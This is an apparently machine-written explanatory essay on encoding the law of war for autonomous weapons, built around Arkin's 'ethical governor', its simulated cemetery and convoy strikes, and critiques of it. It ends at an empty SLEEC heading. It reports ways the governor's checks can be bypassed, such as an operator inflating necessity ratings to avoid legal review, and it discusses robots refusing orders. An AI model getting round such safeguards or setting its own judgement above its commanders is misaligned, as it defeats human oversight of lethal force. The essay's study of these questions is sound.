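# Rules on the lawful use of lethal force in autonomous agents: how to encode them and keep them consistent with other values

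## The law on lethal force and the machines it must govern

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and customs that governs conduct in armed conflict. It forbids some uses of lethal force but not others, and military orders add further limits and sometimes a duty to fire. The law's drafters had soldiers and commanders in mind. Engineers have since tried to encode parts of it for machines, at first as logical conditions that software checks before a drone may fire, and more recently as written instructions to a language model. How hard this is depends on what the law requires and what kind of machine has to comply.

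### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and software that advises

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch, which opposes such weapons, uses a similar definition in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), describing systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. International forums have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

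The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation. The practical sign of such a weapon is that the person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, or when, or where. It need not look like a robot, and Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that it need not use artificial intelligence either. A ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles counts, even if a sailor stands by to stop it. The directive's term for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

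The operator of a remotely piloted drone controls the aircraft from elsewhere, picks the target and fires. An autonomous weapon may have an identical airframe, so a photograph of a drone does not show which kind it is.

A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two and engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may track and rank them, time the shot and guide the missile. The operator may also select a group, but the directive counts this as human selection only if it is a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. An order to "destroy that column" therefore leaves the selection with a person, while "destroy any tank of this type in the valley" leaves the software to decide what the order covers.

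Advisory software, which proposes targets to a person but cannot fire, falls outside the definition, though this boundary is disputed. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because a person who supervises several systems may lack the time or information to reject a bad recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that updating the existing terms would be enough. Whatever the label, advisory software can pass a doubtful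 case to a person, while an autonomous weapon out of radio contact needs rules that cover every case it meets, even if the rule is to hold fire.

### The main duties and where they stand

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

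The rule of **distinction** in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank's nature is almost enough to qualify it. A filling station may qualify one week, because an armoured unit refuels there, and not the next. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)), so whether a person may be attacked can also change. In case of doubt, Articles 50(1) and 52(3) require parties to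 treat a person as a civilian and to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use.

**Proportionality.** Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so an attack's lawfulness under this test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how the strike turned out. The article gives no number and no common unit for harm and advantage, and people dispute whether a machine could compute the comparison. Lawyers call this kind of test a standard because applying it takes judgement, unlike a rule with fixed conditions.

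**Precautions.** Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Some of these precautions seem possible to automate. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting specialists have suggested that software could check a proposed target against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

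Article 57(2)(b) is harder to apply because the duty it imposes continues after launch. It requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate. If the only sensor near the target is on a drone with no link to its operators, no person can discover these facts, so only the drone's software can perform the check.

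**The wounded and the surrendered.** Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". This includes anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers more generally, and Article 40 of the Protocol forbids ordering that there be no survivors. The difficulty for a machine is how quickly a person's status can change, since a soldier who was a lawful target can gain full protection by raising both hands.

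All these articles address states and people. The directive likewise places the duty to comply with the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. A rule in the weapon's software is therefore a way for those people to meet their own obligations. Some lawyers conclude that existing law is enough, because whoever deploys the weapon is responsible for it. Others reply that criminal liability usually depends on intent, which is hard to establish when the operator never saw the target.

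### How the layers stack

The rules on lethal force come in four layers. Treaty law is at the top, followed by national policy, such as the directive. Rules of engagement come next; these are the orders in which a military authority sets out when and how its forces may use force. The order for a particular mission is at the bottom. Each layer may narrow but not widen the permissions of the layer above.

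A little set notation makes the point exact. In a given situation, let *L* be the set of acts that the law of war permits, *N* the acts that national policy permits, *R* those that the rules of engagement permit and *M* those that the mission order permits. What the force may do is the intersection

*L* ∩ *N* ∩ *R* ∩ *M*.

A commander can shrink the intersection by issuing a stricter order, but approving an act outside *L* does not add it to the intersection.

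A lower layer may add duties, but it cannot cancel one imposed from above. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention obliges the parties to search for and collect the wounded, and a mission order to leave them would not remove that obligation. The slogan that lower layers "only restrict" is therefore true only of permissions. Software that stores every rule as a restriction on firing cannot represent a duty such as collecting the wounded.

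The directive states a lower-layer rule in terms that an engineer could test. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The directive also combines the layers in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A strike can therefore be lawful under the treaties and still count as a failure.

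The same glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. A weapon therefore cannot satisfy the policy simply by never firing, even though it would break none of the prohibitions on attack.

### Prohibition, obligation and permission

Rules on force come in three kinds. A prohibition states what an agent must not do, an obligation what it must do, and a permission what it may do. Logicians define all three using one operator, O, where O(*a*) means "act *a* is obligatory". Act *a* is forbidden when O(not *a*) holds, and permitted when O(not *a*) does not hold. In a consistent set of rules, every obligatory act is also permitted, but a permitted act need not be obligatory. An act is optional when the agent has no duty to do it and no duty to refrain from it.

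In an invented case, a drone patrols a road at night with no civilians nearby. The rules of engagement allow attacks on military vehicles but not on soldiers on foot. The mission order is to destroy rocket launchers inside a marked area. It also permits attacks on other military vehicles there, but no attacks outside the area.

| What the drone finds | Law of war | Rules of engagement | Mission order | Attack is |
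|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher inside the area | permits | permit | requires | obligatory |
| Military truck inside the area | permits | permit | permits | optional |
| Rocket launcher outside the area | permits | permit | forbids | forbidden |
| Sleeping enemy soldier | permits | forbid | gives no leave | forbidden |
| Enemy soldier with raised hands | forbids | forbid | gives no leave | forbidden, and no order can change that |

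In the truck's row, the attack is permitted but not required. A commander might spare the truck to follow it, to save a missile for a launcher, or out of reluctance to kill the driver for little gain. The treaties do not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. A duty to use force comes from a mission order or from rules below the treaties, such as the American standing rules of engagement, which make defending one's own unit an obligation as well as a right.

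Software can lose this distinction without anyone noticing. A program that maximises the number of targets destroyed, subject only to the prohibitions, treats every permitted target as one it must attack, so it would hit the truck every time.

"Permitted" is also ambiguous in a way that human readers of the rules rarely have to resolve. An act is permitted in the weak sense if no rule forbids it, and in the strong sense only if a rule expressly allows it. The two senses differ wherever the rules have a gap, and drafters always leave gaps. If no one thought to mention an object, the weapon may fire at it if its designer used the weak sense, but holds fire if the designer used the strong one.

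### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Weapons that fit the definition have reportedly already killed people in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts two cases from press reports. About two years earlier, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that describes the weapon accurately, whether it complied with the rule on surrender depended entirely on what the operators knew about the field before launch.

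The other case is from July 2026, when a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance and no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees an accountability gap because the operators selected a category of target but no specific victim. However, if they had programmed in this particular gas station, a person had selected the target, and the weapon was semi-autonomous under the American definitions. The immediate cause also seems to have been a collision, which better software for recognising civilians might not have prevented. The clearest legal question is whether the tanks were a military objective, and it arose before anyone launched the drone.

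Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for a group of governmental experts. The group will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form, including whether it should bind states. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and because the convention works by consensus, a few states can block what most want. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for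 negotiations. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. No treaty has yet been written specifically for these weapons, so programmers have to work from general law and any national policy.

American policy is changing. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 bans no class of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Several uses are exempt from that review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security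 Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he worried a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce human judgment. The update was due in early September, but on 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 text as the governing policy. No successor appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

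Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill from June that would write the review process into law. The bill would also require means for operators to intervene and records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target. It would prohibit any use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

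The targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to strike, changed in April 2026 without public notice. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, the new text describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. It also states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, had already clashed with it over fully autonomous weapons, in a dispute about whether a supplier may refuse lawful uses.

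The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions that rely on AI, but does not provide them. Anyone who tries to supply them will have to settle three questions. The first is how to write the rules so that software can apply them, including rules that depend on a word like "excessive". The second is what to do when a rule conflicts with another rule, the mission, or values the law does not address. The third is how to keep the rules consistent as lawyers add exceptions, commanders issue orders, and new cases arise.

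## Prohibitions and obligations as a filter on a weapon's actions

The first worked-out design for software that applies such rules to a weapon was the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology and presented in 2009. The governor sits between a robot's control system and its weapons. When the control system proposes an attack, the governor allows it, changes the weapon or the aim, or blocks it. It ran only in simulation, and Arkin never intended it for use in the field. The design is old but still useful to study, because it is small enough to follow line by line and most of its weak points come from choices that any later designer also has to make.

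The US Army Research Office funded the work with $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the project was "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any of his earlier ones from the Defense Department. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) state the project's hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually act more humanely than human soldiers. They took the name "governor" from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine running within safe bounds.

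Write ρ for the response that the control system proposes and *U* for the set of lethal responses that break a rule. The governor then computes

*g*(ρ) = ρ if ρ is not in *U*, and *g*(ρ) = ∅ if it is,

where ∅ means no attack. When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the reason to the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action, and alerts the operator. Arkin and colleagues also let it substitute an acceptable response for the blocked one.

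### What a stored rule contains

Each rule is a record with seven fields. The designers published one complete enough to follow, a rule that protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Entry in the published example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | prohibition or obligation | prohibition |
| Origin | source of the rule | laws of war |
| Active | whether the rule applies on this mission | active |
| Brief description | label for people | cultural proximity prohibition |
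| Full description | the law or order in words | bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Classification | sorts rules into groups, such as discrimination or proportionality, to order the checks | left out |
| Logical form | the condition that triggers the rule | target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The software acts on the type, the active flag and the logical form. The descriptions let an operator find out why the governor blocked an attack.

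In this example, the description prohibits attacking a building, but the logical form prohibits attacking anything near one. The law is narrower than the logical form, since a tank parked beside a museum can be a lawful target if the attacker takes precautions to protect the museum. Someone also has to decide how many metres count as "near". The software doesn't compare the description with the logical form, so a lawyer who read only the description would approve a different rule from the one that runs.

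The logical form joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", and has no equivalent of the obligation operator O. Arkin and colleagues thought they could omit it because the law of war and the rules of engagement set out forbidden and required acts fairly clearly. Omitting it keeps the software simple and fast, but "must" and "must not" then exist only as labels in the type field, and the program cannot reason about how one duty affects another.

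Long-term memory holds the law of war and the standing rules of engagement, and changing the law there requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the orders for the current mission. This division roughly follows the layers of law and orders, but it has no place for the duty to collect the wounded, because long-term memory contains only prohibitions and the obligations in short-term memory are all duties to attack.

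### From sensor readings to permission to fire

The perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class, and the target counts as identified only if λ is at least τ. If λ is below τ, the robot holds fire and may manoeuvre for a better view. The treaty rule on cases of doubt doesn't specify a threshold, so τ is a policy choice. If λ were an accurate probability and τ were 0.95, one in twenty of the targets that just met the threshold would be misclassified.

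Another component combines the sensor data with maps and mission settings and turns them into assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds this list every time the control system proposes an action. The governor then goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that someone has authorised lethal force, that military necessity exists, and that someone has accepted responsibility.
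2. It checks that the target counts as identified.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. If the condition of even one is true, it blocks the attack. If the reason is that the target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem, asks for a new plan and continues the mission.
4. It evaluates the active obligations. At least one must be true, or the robot holds fire and continues the mission.
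5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within a limit, and allows the attack only if it finds them.

The 2009 pseudocode went directly from the search to "engage target", although under the accompanying design, a failed search was a reason to block. The version in Arkin and colleagues adds an explicit test of whether the search succeeded.

Let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the conditions of the active prohibitions and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ those of the active obligations. Steps 2 to 4 then come down to one formula:

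(λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(*f*₁ ∨ … ∨ *f*ₘ) ∧ (*o*₁ ∨ … ∨ *o*ₙ)

The filter allows an attack only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. It therefore blocks any attack that is merely optional, like the one on the military truck in the earlier patrol example. This default is cautious, but it takes away the commander's discretion, because anyone who wants the drone to be able to attack trucks has to write an order requiring it to do so.

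In the software, the rules called "obligations" are a second condition the robot must meet before it can fire, so the name is misleading. If the control system never proposes an attack, the governor has nothing to evaluate and cannot detect that the robot has failed in an obligation to fire. If the search in step 5 fails, the obligation lapses.

### Military necessity against civilian harm

For step 5, a person first rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. This rating sets how much collateral damage the governor will allow.

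| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 | medium |
| 4 | medium |
| 5 (high) | high |

The designers called these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a proposal for real operations. But even with better numbers, the table would allow an attack on a target rated 5 whatever the civilian toll, because "High" is the top category and has no ceiling. The treaty ban on excessive harm applies to even the most valuable targets. Whether any table can stand in for the word "excessive" is disputed more widely, but a table for this purpose would at least need a limit in its last row.

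The program starts with the most effective weapon against the target. From the release positions where that weapon would destroy the target, it discards any that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates "carnage", a total that covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If the harm there is within the limit, the search ends. If not, the program tries the next most effective weapon, and if no weapons are left to try, it blocks the attack.

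Arkin and colleagues relate this step to Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that attackers foresee but do not intend. Walzer's principle also requires attackers to try to reduce those deaths, even to their own disadvantage. The procedure only partly does this. It finds the least harmful release point for the most effective acceptable weapon, but never compares the result with the harm a smaller weapon would cause.

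### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A fixed-wing drone flew a set route with orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The necessity rating was 2 because no high-priority targets were known in the area. To make sure the governor was used, the designers had the control system propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

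In the first case, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The evidence list includes "target is identified" and "target is near a cultural landmark", because the designers counted the cemetery as a landmark. Both parts of the cultural property rule are true, so the governor blocks the attack at step 3. It never checks the obligations or estimates harm, so a necessity rating of 5 would have made no difference. None of the published rules mentions funerals, so the soldiers' protection depends on their location. The same rule would not have blocked the attack if they had gathered in an open field, or once they had walked far enough from the graves.

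In the second case, an enemy convoy is in the other kill zone, with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks the attack outright, and an order to engage enemy convoys makes it obligatory. The program tries the GBU-12 first. Some release points would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out. Others would damage the apartment building, which no prohibition covers, but the expected casualties are too high for the necessity rating of 2. The program then finds a point that spares both buildings. The blast may still kill whoever is in the taxi, but that counts as low collateral damage, which the table allows at necessity 2, so the governor permits the attack.

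The result depends heavily on the human input. If the person who rated the target had entered 1 instead of 2, the table would have allowed no collateral damage, and that bomb could not have been used because every position left some risk to civilians.

The choice of weapon matters as much. In the designers' invented figures for a small convoy, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of success and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. If the shots were independent, firing all four Hellfires would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), probably without harming the people in the taxi unless it was right beside the convoy. A commander might well prefer the bomb, but Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimizing civilian harm. The program never compares the 31-percentage-point difference in success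 with the danger to the people in the taxi, because it stops at the first weapon that falls within the limit.

The two cases also treat protected places differently. The system forbids attacking a target near a cemetery, whatever the weapon, but allows attacking one near a hospital as long as the blast misses the building. There is no obvious legal reason to give a cemetery the wider protection. The designers probably based one rule on distance and the other on damage, and nothing in the system would flag the difference.

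### Missing facts and clashing rules

The simulations showed that the logic runs, but they did not measure how often a drone with a governor would attack the wrong people, because the simulator supplied correct identifications. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their research assumes accurate identification, which they say was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expected machines to eventually identify targets better than people do, because machines process data faster and can combine data from sensors at many vantage points.

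Until then, whether the governor blocks an attack depends on its evidence list. A prohibition blocks an attack when its condition is true, and the software seems to treat any assertion missing from the list as false. If the map omits a clinic, the rule on medical facilities does not protect it. If the vision software fails to recognise raised hands, the rule on surrender does not block the attack. Requiring an obligation before any attack offers some protection against such gaps, since an unforeseen kind of target will usually match no order to attack, but a broad order such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" removes most of that protection.

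Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use mathematical logic and theoretical computer science to look for more basic limits on moral behaviour in machines. Such limits probably do not affect the governor's rule check, because a program can always evaluate a finite set of true-or-false conditions in a finite number of steps. They are more likely to affect the software that works out what a strike will do and who is nearby, but the difficulty of perception seems a bigger obstacle there than any logical limit.

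Holding fire satisfies every prohibition on attacking, so two prohibitions can never leave the governor without a lawful option. When a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, the governor follows the prohibition because it checks prohibitions first. This gives a sensible answer for the cemetery, but no answer when two obligations compete, for example when two convoys appear and the drone has one bomb left. It also gives a bad answer when holding fire is the breach. If the drone's orders are to defend a field hospital and the attackers are standing next to a church, the governor blocks the defence.

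No step compares the stored rules with each other before launch. Suppose a mission order requires the drone to attack every convoy in a valley, while a standing rule forbids all attacks there. The commander would learn that the order was impossible only after the drone had flown the entire mission, blocked each attack and reported the rule responsible.

In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the rules of engagement for Kosovo contradict each other. One rule, as quoted in Arkin's 2009 book, protects civilian objects from attack, while another makes an enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as covering airliners and concludes that the rules cannot serve as binding instructions.

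The governor checks prohibitions first, but this protects an airliner only if the software has already classed it as civilian. The rule on "enemy aircraft" is presumably meant to cover only military aircraft, but a programmer who took it literally might use it to define what counts as a military target. The airliner would then never enter the evidence list as a civilian object, and the prohibition would not apply. Checking prohibitions first resolves a conflict between two rules, but not one between the definitions they rely on.

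### Matthias's objections and Arkin's defence

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, starts with the governor metaphor and argues that a war robot creates a conflict of interest that Watt's steam engine does not. An engine's operator has every reason to want the governor to work, because the engine might explode without it. A military operator wants to win, but the restraints partly protect the enemy. Matthias concludes that the proposed design cannot control a robot effectively.

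The convoy shows how this could happen. An operator who wants it destroyed only has to raise the necessity rating and can leave the laws in long-term memory unchanged. "Cannot" still seems too strong, because someone other than the operator could set the ratings or audit them. Matthias's own conditions in the interview support this, since they would have independent third parties design the moral software, let the public inspect the code, and require approval through a democratic process. Matthias does not expect any military to accept these conditions.

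Arkin's safeguard against misuse is a companion program called the "responsibility advisor", and *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that an operator can stop any attack. The operator can also insist on an attack that the governor has blocked, but the program first explains the refusal, two people must then sign off, and a message goes to military lawyers for review.

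This makes an override harder and leaves a record. But the prohibitions, which Arkin and colleagues call inviolable, constrain only the machine. Two people can still release the weapon by signing for it, though their signatures don't make the strike lawful. An operator who had entered a higher necessity rating beforehand might never need the override, so the lawyers would get no message.

Matthias makes a more fundamental objection about conscience, arguing that the governor leaves out dissent because it treats ethics as the correction of deviations from a reference action. Soldiers have sometimes saved lives by refusing orders, and Matthias asks what the Third Reich would have done with robots that obeyed every command. The governor does block orders that break a stored rule, but it cannot reject the rules themselves, which a criminal government would write to suit its own aims.

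The public may want more than the governor offers. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59% of respondents to a survey, the first part of the Army project, thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young, educated man from the United States or Western Europe who liked technology, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion in general.

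Matthias also argues that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. He is partly right. The boundary of a kill zone and the protection of a hospital are the same kind of record, and the algorithm enforces both absolutely, even though a commander may redraw the boundary at any time but may never waive the hospital's protection. The two stores partly address this problem by making law harder to change than orders, but there is no store for moral considerations beyond law and orders.

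Lawyers raised a related doubt about Arkin's book in comments accompanying Park's synopsis of it, *Ronald C. Arkin*. Sarah Knuckey finds Arkin's writing on programming the law potentially too optimistic, because lawyers fiercely dispute the meaning of terms such as direct participation in hostilities. Philip Alston calls the idea of reducing the law to programmable formulae far more problematic than Arkin suggests, and adds that the Pentagon's funding of such work has helped to soothe consciences.

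In an interview by Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin responded to doubts about scope by saying that the project never tried to capture all the laws of war. Arkin said that programmers should encode only the rules relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and that armies should use the systems in high-intensity wars between states and not in counter-insurgency. This restriction is reasonable and makes the rules far easier to write, but it fits the convoy case badly, because one bomb there could hit a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi.

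In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin defends his approach more broadly by comparing robots with soldiers. He expects robots to behave better than people, though not perfectly, because they need not shoot first to protect themselves and feel no anger. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating noncombatants or needlessly damaging their property. About 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

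A machine without anger or loyalty to its comrades might avoid many of these serious failings. But they are mostly failures of will by people who could tell who was a civilian, whereas a robot's typical failures would be in perception. Comparing the two would require putting soldiers and robots through the same situations and counting the wrongful attacks, which the governor's simulations did not do. Arkin's own list of "daunting problems remaining" includes telling combatants from noncombatants and turning treaties into a form that machines can use.

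### Checking a finished choice or limiting the choices

Arkin's wider architecture also had a component called ethical behavioural control, which works earlier than the filter. It builds the constraints into each of the robot's behaviours, so that each behaviour should propose only lawful responses. A filter picks the possible action with the highest value to the mission and then blocks it if it is unlawful, whereas a system with the constraints built in picks the highest-value action from the lawful ones.

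If the best action is lawful, a filter and a constrained chooser give the same result. If it is unlawful, the filter leaves the robot doing nothing, while the constrained chooser picks the best lawful action. At the cemetery, that might mean following the soldiers until they leave. A robot with a filter could also end up following them, but only after the governor had reported the blocked attack and the planning software had proposed another action. In a fast engagement, that delay could make the mission fail, which gives commanders a reason to switch the filter off. The governor does more than filter, since its search can change the weapon and the release point, but it needs the planner's help to replace an attack with surveillance.

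A filter still has practical advantages. The governor is a separate component that engineers can attach to an existing control system, and a reviewer can inspect its rules without understanding how that system reaches its proposals. Constraints spread across many behaviours are harder to review, and they can also miss the combined effect of those behaviours. For example, one behaviour might turn the aircraft while another releases a bomb, each within its own limits, and the bomb could land somewhere neither had checked. This is a good reason to keep a final check even when the earlier constraints work. Arkin recommended both the governor and behavioural control, although the final report to the Army lists a prototype only of the governor.

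The project did build one component that works after an attack, the "ethical adaptor", which compares the damage a strike actually caused with the estimate. If the damage was worse, a variable that Arkin calls guilt rises and the robot becomes less likely to fire in similar circumstances, until it stops attacking altogether. This gives some protection against bad figures in the weapon tables, but only after at least one strike has done more harm than expected. The adaptor affects only future attacks and creates no duty to get help to the people already hurt.

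## Exceptions, and duties that follow a breach

Arkin's governor blocks an attack whenever any prohibition's condition is met. Much of the law of war does not fit that form, because its rules have exceptions, some exceptions have their own conditions, and some duties begin only once an attack that should not have happened is under way.

Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on civilians in wartime, is a compact example. No one may attack a civilian hospital, but it can lose this protection if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian work, such as firing mortars from the roof. Even then, the attacker must give a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded.

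### The hospital rule as a simple conditional

Let *h* mean that the target is a hospital, *m* that someone is using it for harmful acts, *w* that a warning has gone unheeded for a reasonable time, and *F* that an attack is forbidden. A programmer might begin with one rule for the protection and another for the exception:

*h* → *F*

*h* ∧ *m* ∧ *w* → ¬*F*

If there is a mortar on the roof and the warning has expired, both rules apply, and the program derives both that the attack is forbidden and that it is not. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could also "prove" that it must attack. The failure would be harder to notice in the governor. The prohibition's condition, *h*, is still true, so the governor would keep blocking the attack despite the exception.

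Moving the exception into the condition removes the contradiction:

*h* ∧ ¬(*m* ∧ *w*) → *F*

But now the program must prove that the exception does not apply before it can conclude that the attack is forbidden. If nobody knows whether there is a mortar on the roof, classical logic yields neither *F* nor ¬*F*, and the hospital loses its protection. Under the law, however, the hospital keeps its protection until the attacker has grounds to think the exception applies.

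Logic programming languages such as Prolog address this problem with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. A hospital then stays protected if there is no evidence of misuse. The same default is dangerous when the exception protects someone, as when the governor's sensors miss a surrender. The drafter therefore has to decide which fact the program must prove for each exception.

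### What "unless" leaves open

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the meaning of "do not attack the hospital unless it is misused" does not include permission to attack a misused hospital, although the sentence suggests it in ordinary speech. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It leaves open what she does if she is in Rome, because one could add without contradiction that she may still join remotely. They therefore define "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ.

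The sentence therefore settles only the case in which the hospital is not being misused. If it is being misused, the program's behavior depends on how its designer handles cases the rules don't cover. If anything not forbidden counts as permitted, a mortar on the roof would allow the drone to fire without warning.

The remedy is to write out the other half, as "φ unless ψ, in which case χ". This means (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) drops the word "unless" altogether in favour of an explicit if–then–else. Exceptions to exceptions follow the same pattern. Suppose a commander requests a strike on a hospital. Under the translation that Troquard and colleagues give, the rule becomes three lines:

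- *h* ∧ ¬*m* → do not attack
- *h* ∧ *m* ∧ ¬*w* → do not attack, and issue a warning
- *h* ∧ *m* ∧ *w* → no duty under this rule

The last line does not make the attack lawful, because proportionality and every other rule still apply. The middle line also changes the law slightly. The treaty makes the warning a condition for attacking, so a commander who does not attack the hospital need not give one. The drone has a duty to warn only because the commander has asked for a strike.

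Each added exception lengthens the lines below it, so the translated rule grows with the square of the original's length, which is manageable. But deciding whether a whole set of such rules entails a particular duty is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every set. This affects checking the rules beforehand more than applying them in flight, when the sensors have already set each condition to true or false and the drone's software only has to find the line that applies.

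### The hospital rule in SLEEC

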